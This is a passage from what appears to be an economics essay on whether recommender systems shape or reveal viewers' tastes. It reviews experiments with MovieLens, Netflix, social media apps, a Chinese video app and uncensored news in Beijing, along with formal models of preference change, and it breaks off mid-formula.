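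All of these checks are weakest when a person is learning about her own taste. If she underestimates how many chess videos are well made, we can show the error by counting them. But we can check a belief about her own enjoyment only against the enjoyment she later reports, which is also where a change of taste would appear. Suppose her first ten chess videos give her 2 units of enjoyment each and all later ones give her 4. A defender of fixed tastes can say that she was always someone who enjoys chess videos more after the first ten, and has now found this out. As with Paul's transformative experiences, we could not have tested this by describing the later videos to her beforehand.

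### Forecasts of unseen films

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) asked users of MovieLens for forecasts of this kind. MovieLens is a non-commercial website that predicts how many stars each user would give a film. Users watch the films elsewhere and come back to rate them, so the site has no commercial reason to favour one film over another.

For each user, the researchers listed the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to a control group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a recommendation group. When a user visited the site, up to once a day, a survey showed her the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation groups, without the site's predicted ratings. She said which she had seen, how many stars she expected to give the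 others and how sure she was. The home page then offered her eight "top picks", all from the recommendation group. The survey made users think about the exposure-only films without recommending them, so those films show the effect of a reminder alone.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users between March and October 2021. Among the films that users saw in the survey or the top picks, and the films matched with them, they watched the following shares:

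| Group of films | Watched, using viewing dates | Watched, using all new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

A recommendation therefore added 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points to the effect of a reminder. The column based on viewing dates is more reliable than the last column, where the effect of the reminder alone looks much larger, perhaps because the survey prompted users to rate films they had seen long before.

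Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra viewing largely to information. But the top picks also appeared prominently on the home page, each next to a link to its trailer and cast, so some of the difference could come from more exposure instead. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page by about 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. The survey alone had no such effect.

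The forecasts help show what role beliefs played. Users were about 1 point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about 3 points less likely if they were very unsure than if they were very sure. But on average, recommending a film did not change users' certainty or bring their forecasts closer to the site's prediction. It did both only when they had been very unsure beforehand. Even for the least certain users, the estimates imply that forecasts moved only about 0.06 stars towards the prediction and uncertainty fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Given the link between beliefs and viewing, changes of this size would raise viewing by only about 0.1 points.

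Aridor and colleagues reply, fairly, that they could ask for a second forecast only if the user had not yet watched the film, which leaves out the people whom the recommendation had persuaded most. Users watched fewer than 4 in 100 of the recommended films, so a large change of belief in those few cases could explain the whole effect and still be missing from the data. Because those cases are missing, the experiment is much better evidence that recommendations do more than remind people than that they work through beliefs. In a later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information matters more than bringing films to people's attention, particularly for less experienced consumers, as we would expect if people were learning.

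Watching a film seems to teach people more about similar films than having it recommended does. Users were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched, but recommendations for similar films had no detectable effect on their certainty.

The experiment could not have detected a change in taste. It compared films for the same person, so if a month of recommended thrillers had given her a taste for thrillers, she would have watched more of the thrillers in the control group too. On average, users' forecasts matched the ratings they gave after watching, which suggests that they knew their tastes fairly well, at least for the films they chose. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a procedure for collecting more such forecasts. With a long enough series of forecasts and ratings for one kind of film, researchers could look for the two patterns of surprise directly.

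### Uncensored news in Beijing

People who expect little from something may never try it, and so never learn that they would value it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied university students in Beijing who could have read uncensored foreign news cheaply but mostly did not. Chen and Yang gave some of the students 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet controls.

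Free access alone made almost no difference to what students read. According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, 45% of the students who received only the software never activated it. The others used it for Google, YouTube and social media but spent virtually no time on blocked foreign news sites.

A randomly chosen group also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters told them about foreign news outlets and how differently these outlets reported sensitive events. The students hardly responded. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. They began to read the site and kept reading it after the quizzes ended, for the remaining year of the experiment. Averaged over everyone who received the software, the encouragement added 3.4 minutes a week, about a quarter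 of the time that paying subscribers in the United States spent on the newspaper's website (about 12.9 minutes a week).

The amount the encouraged students would pay for software of this kind also rose by $1.05 a month, or 34%. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it, while fewer than 1% of the control group bought one. Some of this demand was for uses other than news, since about 21% of the students who had received only the software also intended to keep their access.

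Chen and Yang think that the students had underestimated foreign news. They asked all the students to rate, from 0 to 10, how much more a person would learn from a foreign outlet after reading about the same event in a domestic one. Students who already used the software before the experiment gave higher ratings than the others. After months of reading, the encouraged students raised their ratings, while the control group did not. The encouraged students also came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. Students who received the newsletters and quizzes but not the software showed no such change, so the researchers' apparent endorsement of foreign news cannot explain it.

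The failure of the newsletters fits the idea that news is an experience good, because the students had to read it to discover its value. It fits a habit equally well, since hearing that a newspaper exists does not create a habit of reading it. The students' behavior in particular weeks is more informative. When the Panama Papers appeared in April 2016, they spent 157% more time on the site than usual, and their reading time jumped similarly in other weeks when many stories were missing from the domestic press. The share of students who visited regularly changed much less. The steady visits could be a habit, but the extra reading suggests that the students valued news they could not get elsewhere.

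Chen and Yang say they did not design the experiment to separate beliefs from preferences. Besides habit, they mention the mental effort of a first visit and procrastination over installing the software. They rightly add that habit alone would not necessarily change what students believed about foreign news, but a student who had come to enjoy the site might also have begun to think more highly of it. A survey after the first quiz could have helped. If students had found the site far more useful than they expected on that first visit, learning would be the natural explanation.

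Some of the other changes are harder to classify. Of seven questions about censored events, the encouraged students answered about 0.9 more correctly. They also forecast lower Chinese growth, trusted the central government less, and became more likely to say that living in a democracy was important to them. This preference could be derived, since someone who learns that her government has hidden things from her has a new reason to want a free press and elections. It could also be fundamental, and to find out, one would have to ask how much she would value democracy if her government were as honest as she used to believe.

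### Ratings pulled towards a displayed number

Using surprise as a sign of learning assumes that a person's rating after watching does not depend on what she expected. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 article by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, gives reason to doubt this. In two of its three laboratory experiments, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the recommender system's rating they had seen beforehand. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Adomavicius and colleagues also found that it was linear over a range of changes to the displayed rating, so if one extra displayed star raised people's own ratings by 0.2, two would raise them by about 0.4.

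Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars on her own, but gives it 3.4 because the system displayed a 5. She may have enjoyed it more, as people can enjoy a meal more when they believe the chef is famous. Or she may have enjoyed it just as much as she otherwise would have, but been unsure whether that meant 3 stars or 4 and used the displayed number as a guide. She may also have forgotten the dull scenes and filled the gaps in her memory with what the system had led her to expect.

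Memory is the least likely of these explanations because she rated the programme straight after watching, though she still had to sum up the whole programme in one number. Researchers could test whether her enjoyment changed by recording her reactions during the programme. They could test whether only her use of the scale changed by telling her afterwards that the displayed number was arbitrary and letting her revise her answer. If she went back to 3, the displayed number had probably affected her report rather than what she felt while watching.

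Evidence from spending counts against the view that displayed ratings change only how people use the rating scale. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) write in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that earlier research had found effects on consumers' economic behaviour as well as on their ratings. But someone might pay more for a song with a high displayed rating because she takes the rating as evidence that the song is good. The rating would then have changed her belief about the song, perhaps to a false one, rather than her preferences. A higher rating for one programme also doesn't show that someone ranks kinds of programme differently, so these experiments can't establish that preferences changed.

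The effect still matters for other evidence in this area. MovieLens displays predicted ratings on its home page, so its users' forecasts and their later ratings may both drift towards the predicted rating. If so, the close match between the two is weaker evidence that users knew their own tastes. Similarly, if a system displays a 5 and the viewer answers 3.4 rather than 3, the system's error looks smaller, although its prediction was no better.

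### Exposure that speeds up or blocks learning

A viewer can learn her tastes only from what she watches, even if her ratings are accurate. In the preference-discovery model of Della Lena and colleagues, her tastes are fixed but unknown to her, and a provider chooses what she watches. When she enjoys something more or less than she expected, she attributes the difference to its various features, in proportions that depend on which features she has encountered together before.

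Suppose a viewer doesn't know how much of her enjoyment comes from chess and how much from a certain presenter. Chess is worth 4 to her and the presenter 2, but she estimates 2 for chess and 3 for the presenter. She has seen one chess video without the presenter, one video of the presenter without chess and one that combined them. If she watches another combined video, she expects 5 and gets 6 (leaving out random noise), so under the model's updating rule she raises both estimates by 0.2. If she instead watches chess without the presenter, she expects 2 and gets 4. She then raises her estimate for chess by 0.8 and lowers the one for the presenter by 0.4, because she now attributes to chess some of the enjoyment she had credited to the presenter.

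| | Chess | Presenter | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 2 | Chess |
| Estimate before the video | 2 | 3 | Presenter |
| After a combined video | 2.2 | 3.2 | Presenter |
| After chess without the presenter | 2.8 | 2.6 | Chess |

The combined video makes her overrate the presenter even more than before. If the provider shows her only combined videos from then on, her estimates approach 2.5 for chess and 3.5 for the presenter, which correctly add up to 6. She will still rank the presenter above chess, however many she watches. In the model, she learns her true tastes only if her experiences keep varying in every direction, so that she can separate each thing's contribution from the others'.

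Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider can slow a viewer's learning, even without knowing what she likes or believes, by offering the combinations that dominate her past consumption, which they call popularity-biased exposure. Combinations that break the usual pattern speed up learning. In the example, she learns more slowly from the combined video than from a video with only chess or only the presenter. A recommender system that mostly repeats familiar combinations could therefore keep a viewer from discovering her tastes, even if nobody intended it to.

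To an observer, a person in this position may seem to have no settled preferences. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so their answers depend on context. The model produces similar behaviour from fixed tastes. Two viewers with the same tastes and past can rank chess and the presenter in opposite orders after a single video, and a viewer can lower her opinion of a presenter after a video in which he did not appear.

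This theoretical result assumes that people have fixed true values. It shows that unstable rankings need not mean unstable tastes, but Slovic could be right that many people have no true value to discover. One could test this by showing both viewers a long run of videos, some with only chess and others with only the presenter. If the viewers have the same fixed tastes, their rankings should converge. If the rankings stayed apart, either the model would be wrong about them or their tastes would have differed all along. Convergence would not be conclusive, though, because the videos could have given both viewers the same new taste.

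## Evidence from phones, streaming services and video feeds

Researchers could show people such a long and varied series of videos in a laboratory, but few companies would replace a profitable feed with one. The tests that economists used for cigarettes are also hard to apply, because they rely on prices. Video apps charge nothing for the next clip, and streaming services charge the same monthly fee whatever their subscribers watch. Economists therefore cannot measure how demand for chess videos responds to a price, or whether news of a price rise changes what people watch today.

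Researchers can instead make viewing take extra time, pay people to use an app less or, with the company's help, change what the system shows. Payment comes closest to a price. If someone earns $2.50 for every hour she stays off an app, each hour she spends on it costs her $2.50 in forgone payment.

### Paying people to stay off social media

For *Digital Addiction*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In the spring and summer of 2020, an app on the participants' Android phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the main analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on these before the treatments began.

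A random quarter of the participants learned they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use, but only during a three-week period that began three weeks later. The table compares them with participants who were not offered the bonus.

| Three-week period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the bonus began | 5 minutes |
| While the bonus was in force | 56 minutes (39%) |
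| First three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

Participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, so past use affects present use. This is true state dependence in Heckman's sense, because a lottery determined who got the bonus. Allcott and colleagues call it habit formation, but add that the term could also cover learning and investment. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, repeats this point. For example, some participants may have discovered that they enjoyed an evening without Facebook, or deleted an app and not bothered to reinstall it.

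The feeds may also have changed. Someone who spends an hour less a day on social media gives the recommender systems less to learn from, so their recommendations may suit her less. The tracking app recorded which app was open but not what was on the screen, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lasting reduction came from changes in the users and how much from changes in their feeds.

Participants hardly prepared for the bonus. The 5-minute reduction before it began was only marginally significant. Most of it came soon after the announcement, whereas people planning ahead should have cut down most just before the payments started. In the second half of the waiting period, the reduction was 2 minutes, about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

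Yet the participants understood their habits well. They expected the bonus to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual 56, and correctly predicted that some of the reduction would last. They foresaw these effects but did not respond to the announcement of the bonus. A missing response may therefore not be a sign of myopia, as economists usually assume. The households in West Bengal, by contrast, did respond to the news of future monitoring.

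### A habit stock for screen time

Allcott and colleagues describe these results with a stock like the one in Becker and Murphy's theory:

s_{t+1} = ρ(s_t + x_t)

Here x_t is use in a three-week period, s_t is the habit stock at its start, and ρ is the fraction that survives into the next period. The user's utility is

½ηx² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

where p is the price of an hour and ξ is how appealing the apps are to someone with no habit. As in the theory of rational addiction, η is negative, a positive ζ makes another hour more attractive to someone with a larger stock, and φ is the stock's direct effect on her utility. When the moment of choice comes, she also feels a temptation worth γ for each hour, which she would have left out if she had chosen in advance.

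Since participants hardly looked ahead, the main version of the model assumes that they consider only the present. Their use is then

x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ)/(−η)

so each extra unit of stock adds λ = ζ/(−η) to their use. The first reduction after the bonus ended came from the habit that participants had failed to build while they were being paid, so 19 = λρ × 56. The next came from the lower use in both earlier periods, so 12 = λ(ρ × 19 + ρ² × 56). Dividing the second equation by the first gives

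ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 = 0.29

or 0.30 before rounding. With λ at 1.15, an extra minute a day for three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes a day over the next three.

The estimate of temptation comes from a second treatment, which let a random 60% of participants set daily limits on their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, and most users could not override them immediately. The feature was optional, but 78% of the group still had limits that would have restricted their usual use in the last weeks of the study. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Like the smokers who tore up dollar bills, these people wanted to restrict their own later choices. Some users who reached a limit could get more time only by waiting for up to 20 minutes, but Allcott and colleagues left the comparison of waiting times for a separate paper.

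The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, 24 minutes is its immediate effect. Its long-run effect is larger, because using the apps more now builds a habit of using them more later. With these estimates, the habit from each minute of steady use adds another 0.49 minutes, so the long-run effect is

24.3/(1 − 0.49) = 48 minutes a day

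or 31% of the original 153. This is the study's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, and the 2026 brief gives the same figure.

However, the experiment did not show the growth on which this figure depends. If limits gradually weaken a habit, their effect should increase over time. Under the same estimates, it should have risen from 24 minutes to about 33, 38 and 41 over the four periods. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week, and averaged 22 minutes, or 16% of use. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep their limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits and to payments.

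It seems best to treat 16% as the effect of the limits and 31% as the model's projection. The true share could be higher than either, because users could override many of the limits and about half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone. The share could also have changed since 2020. According to the brief, short-form video has grown dramatically, and the participants were adults with an average age of 34.

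The model assumes stable preferences in the sense that η, ζ, φ and γ never change. The appeal of the apps, ξ, can vary over time, but not in response to the bonus. Any lasting effect of the bonus must therefore work through the habit stock. But use could follow exactly the same path if three weeks of reduced use made people care less about social media and their interest then slowly returned. The observed path also cannot be evidence against the habit stock, because the model has two parameters, λ and ρ, and uses them to fit the two later reductions perfectly.

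### The feed after one sleep reminder

The bonus gave people a reason to use the same apps less, while the sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese video app changed which videos people saw. The platform scores every candidate video for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Late at night during the campaign, it added a constant to the reminder videos' scores for treated users.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. An average user is served about 400 videos a day, so one boosted clip barely changed the feed. If the whole effect came from people who received a reminder only because of the boost, their late-night use in the campaign week rose by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. These people were already awake with the app open, so the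 increase relative to their own usual late-night use was probably much smaller.

The effect on late-night use halved within a week of the campaign, from 13.8% to 6.9% in the weekly data, and then fell by about 9% a week to 3.6% in the eighth week. Total use rose by about 2% during the campaign and by just under 1% in most of the following weeks. In the last two weeks, the difference in total use was too small to distinguish from zero.

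Luo and colleagues split plays into the number of videos recommended and the play rate, treating the first as determined by the system and the second as the user's response. But the number recommended also partly reflects the user's behaviour, because an endless feed recommends more videos as she keeps swiping.

The make-up of the feed is better evidence of what the system did. Games gained the most, as their share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group (about 4.1% of the feed, up from 3.9%). Anime gained 2.2% and celebrity entertainment 1.5%, while books lost 2.4%. The gains were generally larger in categories that celebrity fans already saw often, as expected if the system had learned from the reminders.

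Play rates rose only slightly, with the rate for celebrity entertainment going from 27.2% to about 27.5%. Luo and colleagues reason that if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increases should have been largest in celebrity-related categories. The estimated relationship was in that direction, but it was much weaker than the one for recommendations and not statistically significant, so they attribute the increases to better matching within each category.

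They also expected the system to learn the most about people to whom it had previously shown a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction. The celebrity share of recommendations rose by 1.7% in the middle fifth of users and did not rise in the fifth who had seen the most celebrity content. But none of the differences between these groups is statistically significant, so the pattern adds little to the case.

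The formal model in their appendix shows how a temporary boost could have a lasting effect. A user has a fixed preference θ for celebrity content, and the system gives such content a share λ of the feed. How well the feed suits her is

1 − (θ − λ)²

Updating takes resources, so the system keeps its old λ until its estimate of θ has moved far enough. Without a boost, that may never happen, because the system rarely shows her celebrities and so gets little evidence of whether she likes them. A boost provides that evidence. In the appendix's example, θ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, which gives a match of 0.84. If the system raises λ to 0.85, the match improves to 0.9975 and she watches more.

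But the match depends only on the distance between θ and λ. If the system had left λ at 0.5 and her own preference had moved to 0.55, the match would also be 0.9975. The model excludes this possibility by assumption. The changed feed is good evidence that λ moved, but it doesn't rule out that θ moved too.

The timing suggests that something besides the changed feed contributed. In the model, a lasting change in the feed produces a lasting increase in viewing. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in the feed exceeded the comparison group's by as much as it had during the campaign, but the extra late-night viewing fell by about three-quarters. A fading habit of staying up with the phone would explain this. The passing novelty of the reminders would also explain at least the sharp fall in the first week.

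The time of day, as well as habit or a change of taste, could explain part of the rise in play rates. If people are less choosy at two in the morning, their daily average would rise simply because they watched more at night. The platform could have tested this by showing both groups the same videos at the same hour and comparing how many they played.

### What Netflix viewers would have watched anyway

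Netflix has another way to separate the effect of recommendations from that of tastes. Its system sometimes varies recommendations at random to learn, so similar people see different titles. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used this variation to model the daily choices of about 2 million American users among some 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. All the researchers worked for Netflix or were paid by it at the time.

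In their model, the utility that user *i* gets from title *j* on day *t* is

u_ijt = A_it·B_j + β_j + ε_ijt

where the bonus β_j counts only if Netflix recommends the title to her, and its size depends on where on the page the title appears. B_j is a list of numbers describing the title, A_it is a matching list of how much the user cares about each characteristic, and ε_ijt is random noise. The bonus stands for both things a recommendation might do, bringing a title to her notice and telling her that she may like it. The MovieLens experiment tried to separate these two effects, but this model does not.

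The model can then estimate how likely people would have been to watch a title if Netflix had not recommended it to them. A title is more popular among the people who get it as a recommendation than among average users who do not, and Zielnicki and colleagues divide this gap into three parts:

- Selection accounts for 51.3%. The people Netflix chooses would have been more likely to watch the title anyway.
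- Exposure accounts for 6.8%. This is the effect of recommending the title to an average user.
- Targeting accounts for 41.9%. The people Netflix chooses respond more to the recommendation than an average user would.

Exposure is a small part of the gap, but it roughly triples an average user's chance of watching. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 without a recommendation. The percentages then imply:

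| Chance of watching on a given day | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| User whom Netflix would choose | 1.61% | 3.04% |

The model gives every user the same bonus for a given title in a given place, so one person responds more than another only because she already likes the title more or has different alternatives. The figure for targeting therefore cannot show that Netflix finds people who are especially open to persuasion. Selection and targeting, which make up 93% of the gap, both depend on the tastes that the model assigns to each user.

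The model infers those tastes from what people have watched. A neural network weights the titles in a user's history and combines them into A_it, so the model assigns the same tastes to two people with the same history. One viewer might have watched five thrillers because Netflix kept putting them at the top of her page, while another searched for the same five by name. The model predicts that both will want the next thriller equally, and if Netflix recommends it to the first viewer, her interest counts as selection. The 51.3% therefore measures what people would watch without today's recommendation, not what they would have wanted if Netflix had never recommended anything to them.

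Zielnicki and colleagues cite Heckman's problem of distinguishing the effect of past choices from lasting differences between people, but say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in "decoupling these two channels". This makes sense for predicting what people will watch next, because a history of thrillers predicts more thrillers whether it created the taste or only revealed it.

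They write that the model lets users' tastes change over time. But the rule that turns a history into tastes is the same for everyone and never changes, so one could just as well describe the model as a single fixed utility function with viewing history as an input. The model, estimated on 2 million people, is an example of the equation U(x, h) = u_h(x), and its success in predicting choices fits both descriptions equally well.

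Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed each of eight groups of about a million users more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. The researchers then calculated diversion ratios. If some titles lose 100 plays because Netflix shows them less, and 8 of those plays go to one drama, the diversion ratio to that drama is 0.08. The model's ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental ones and explained 73% of their variation.

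This strongly supports the model's account of how people switch between titles when the recommendations change. It gives weaker support to the model's account of how tastes develop, because the check compares total viewing and does not track people's choices after the extra recommendations stop. The estimate that random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16% has the same limit. It applies to people with their current tastes and histories, and years of random recommendations would have given them different histories.

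### Putting everyone on the same feed

None of these studies ran the experiment needed for the chess example, which would give a random group of viewers a month of chess recommendations and then show everyone the same videos. Another group could take a chess course instead.

To make the feeds equal, the company would have to freeze both the recommender system and the users' histories from before the experiment, or use a list that is not personalised. If it froze only the algorithm, the algorithm would still use each user's latest history and offer more chess to people who had just spent a month watching it.

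The common feed shows chess to people who had previously seen little of it. If researchers tested the same viewers every week, the groups might become more alike because the comparison group was catching up, not because the effect of the month was fading. To avoid this, they could divide each group at random and test one part immediately, another after a month and another after three months. Until then, everyone would need a feed without chess, because a personalised feed would keep sending chess videos to the people who had played them, which might stop the effect from fading.

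Researchers could collect forecasts of enjoyment from the first video onwards and quiz viewers before and after. They could also ask viewers to choose a playlist for the next day, since someone who plays chess videos only because they are in front of her is unlikely to pick them in advance.

| Explanation for more chess viewing | Still visible on the common feed? | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
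| More or better chess videos | No | Returns only if the supply does |
| Better matching by the system | No | Returns with the personalised feed |
| Learning | Yes | Early videos are more enjoyable than expected |
| Skill | Yes | Quiz scores rise, and the course has a similar effect |
| Habit | Yes | Fades during the break, with no change in quiz scores |
| Less resistance to whatever appears | Yes | Absent from playlists chosen the day before |
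| Changed wants | Yes | Present in those playlists, with accurate forecasts and unchanged quiz scores |

Together, the common feed and the other measures would leave open only the last of the five identification questions, whether a stock grew inside a fixed utility function or the function itself changed. If viewers forecast their enjoyment accurately, learned nothing about chess, chose it a day in advance and still chose it three months later, the natural explanation would be that what they wanted had changed. A defender of fixed tastes could still propose a habit that lasts for years, as the brand preferences of shoppers who moved seem to, but would have to say in advance how such a habit differs from a taste.

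The experiment might need a very large sample. Suppose the share of common-feed videos that each viewer plays has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across viewers. With about 250 viewers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 60,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 points, the size of the increase for celebrity videos during the sleep-reminder campaign. Only a platform could run an experiment of that size, though it could give the quiz and the forecasts to a smaller sample.

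Netflix has already run a test with part of this design. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation algorithm as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the test. The improved system raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. It also shifted viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones.

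These effects held steady or grew during the test. That could be because Netflix kept improving the algorithm, or because people who had tried less famous titles came to like them. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, since the groups had different feeds for the whole 60 days. Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each person's tastes are fixed and the system gets better at finding them. If Netflix had then moved both groups to one algorithm and one set of frozen histories, any remaining difference would have come from a change in the subscribers.

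A platform could get much of the same evidence while keeping its personalised feed. It could fill one place in every twenty with a video drawn at random from a list shared by all users, much as recommender systems already do when they explore. The surrounding videos would still differ between users, and a chess clip may look better after a dull video than after a good one. With enough users, the company could check for this by comparing cases in which the preceding video was the same. If the Chinese platform had inserted random videos in the weeks after its campaign, equal play rates for them among treated and untreated users would have supported the view that only the recommender system had changed. Higher play rates among the treated users would have shown that the viewers had changed too.

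## How recommender models represent preference change

A platform could measure changes in its viewers by inserting random videos into their feeds. Outside researchers can rarely do this, so most computer scientists who study these changes assume them in a model and derive the consequences.

Most of these models, including the one of Netflix viewing, represent each video as a vector, or list of numbers, describing its features, and the viewer as a matching vector of how much she likes each feature. If the features are chess and music, a viewer with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a liking of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 for a pure chess video, (1, 0). Ordinary recommender systems estimate the viewer's vector from her behaviour and usually treat it as fixed, while models of preference change let it change over time.

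### Preferences that reinforce themselves

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. If a viewer with preferences p sees a video q, her new preferences are

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where p·q is her liking for the video and η is the size of the step. If η is 0.5, a chess video moves the viewer from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.8), which rescaling turns into (0.747, 0.664). Her liking for chess has risen from 0.6 to 0.747. If it had started at −0.6, it would have fallen to −0.747. After five chess videos in a row, the first viewer's liking reaches 0.98.

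If the only goal is to please this viewer, a system can repeat any video she likes even slightly until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, leaving her preferences where they started. Repeating even the available video closest to her preferences pulls them towards it. But a random mix of videos on either side of her preferences can hold them roughly in place, provided that suitable videos exist and that each recommendation moves her preferences less than the one before.

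Such a system needs her initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that her reactions distinguish these from any other nearby preferences if the videos she sees cover every direction in which preferences can vary. Suppose her reaction is 0.6 to a chess video and then 0.664 to a music video, (0, 1). The first reaction gives her initial liking for chess. Rescaling after the chess video divided her liking for music by 1.204, so it started at 0.664 × 1.204 = 0.8.

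This calculation requires the features of every video, the step size and reactions measured without noise. Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy reactions to future work and do not estimate anything from real people. Their method assumes a known rule for how preferences change and uses it to recover the initial preferences, so it can't show that preferences do change.

A viewer with fixed preferences of (0.6, 0.664) would have reacted to both videos just as the first viewer did. The model excludes her only because Dean and Morgenstern, for simplicity, give every preference vector a length of 1. More data may not distinguish the two viewers. The music video moves the first viewer's preferences back to exactly (0.6, 0.8), so if the app keeps alternating chess and music, both viewers will always react with 0.6 to chess and 0.664 to music. The app could tell them apart by showing two chess videos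 in a row, because only the first viewer would like the second one more.

### Three effects from psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have found in experiments. They write equations for three:

- **Mere exposure.** People come to like what they meet often. Each recommendation moves the viewer's vector a fraction γ of the way towards the video, whether or not she likes it.
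- **Operant conditioning.** People return to what has rewarded them. The vector moves towards a video that is better than the viewer's past ratings led her to expect, and away from one that is worse.
- **Hedonic adaptation.** People get used to things. The vector moves a fraction γ of the way back to a fixed baseline, whatever the system recommends.

The experiments are better evidence for these effects than for the equations. In one study of images of fictitious products, each extra exposure raised attractiveness ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Curmei and colleagues chose the equations and the values of γ themselves. They also treat seeing a video as the same as watching it. They did not carry out the last step of their proposed method, which is to test a model against data from a working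 recommender system.

Simulations by Curmei and colleagues produced testable predictions. Under operant conditioning, ratings swing up and down because the system finds a video the viewer enjoys and repeats it until her expectations catch up, and then a slight disappointment turns her against it. The researchers know of no such pattern in psychology and accept that their equation may be flawed.

All three equations can describe consumption capital, but mere exposure fits best, because the viewer's vector is a fading record of what she has seen. Hedonic adaptation pulls the viewer back to her baseline regardless of what she watches, which resembles the fading of Becker and Murphy's stock. But the evidence for hedonic adaptation looks more like tolerance, which depends on consumption. In one experiment, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three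 days.

A model of operant conditioning needs one stock for preferences and another for expectations. Two stocks that change at different speeds can produce cycles, as they do in Becker and Murphy's account of binges. But surprise also occurs when people learn, so a viewer who starts watching more of the videos that were unexpectedly good may only be correcting her estimate of their quality rather than changing her preferences.

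### Mere exposure as a fixed utility function

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the viewer's liking is 0.2 for chess and 0.6 for music. One chess video changes these to 0.28 and 0.54, and ten change them to 0.72 and 0.21. To rewrite the model with stable tastes, let S be a stock that starts at (0.2, 0.6), and let

S_{t+1} = 0.9·S_t + 0.1·q_t and U(q, S) = S·q

The function U never changes, and S records what the viewer has watched, giving less weight to older videos. Both versions give the same rating for every video after every history, as the general equivalence proof implies.

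Predictions change only if we give the stock some properties of a real skill. Suppose that watching chess builds a skill at following chess, that this skill does not reduce her enjoyment of music, and that it fades with time away from chess. If half of it fades in a month, the two models predict:

| | Mere exposure, as written | Chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for music after ten chess videos | 0.21 | 0.60 |
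| Chess videos needed before she prefers chess | 4 | 7 |
| Liking for chess after a further month without the app | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Choice after that month | Chess | Music |

The original rule keeps her liking for chess at 0.72 during the break because it changes preferences only when the system recommends something. A chess course would also distinguish the two models.

Foresight could also matter. The viewer with the skill has a reason to sit through some dull chess if she chooses her own videos and cares enough about later ones. With these numbers, watching only chess is better than watching only music if she gives each video more than about 91% of the weight of the one before. The viewer in the original model doesn't plan, because she takes whatever the system recommends.

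An experiment could test any row of the table, but it would test the added assumptions about skill. Someone who believes in changing tastes could equally write a rule in which a new liking for chess doesn't affect the liking for music and fades during a break from playing.

### Estimating preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues try to learn the rule of change from data. They assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, in which the chance that a user picks an item from the list on offer is proportional to

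(the item's share of the list) × e^(β × her liking for it)

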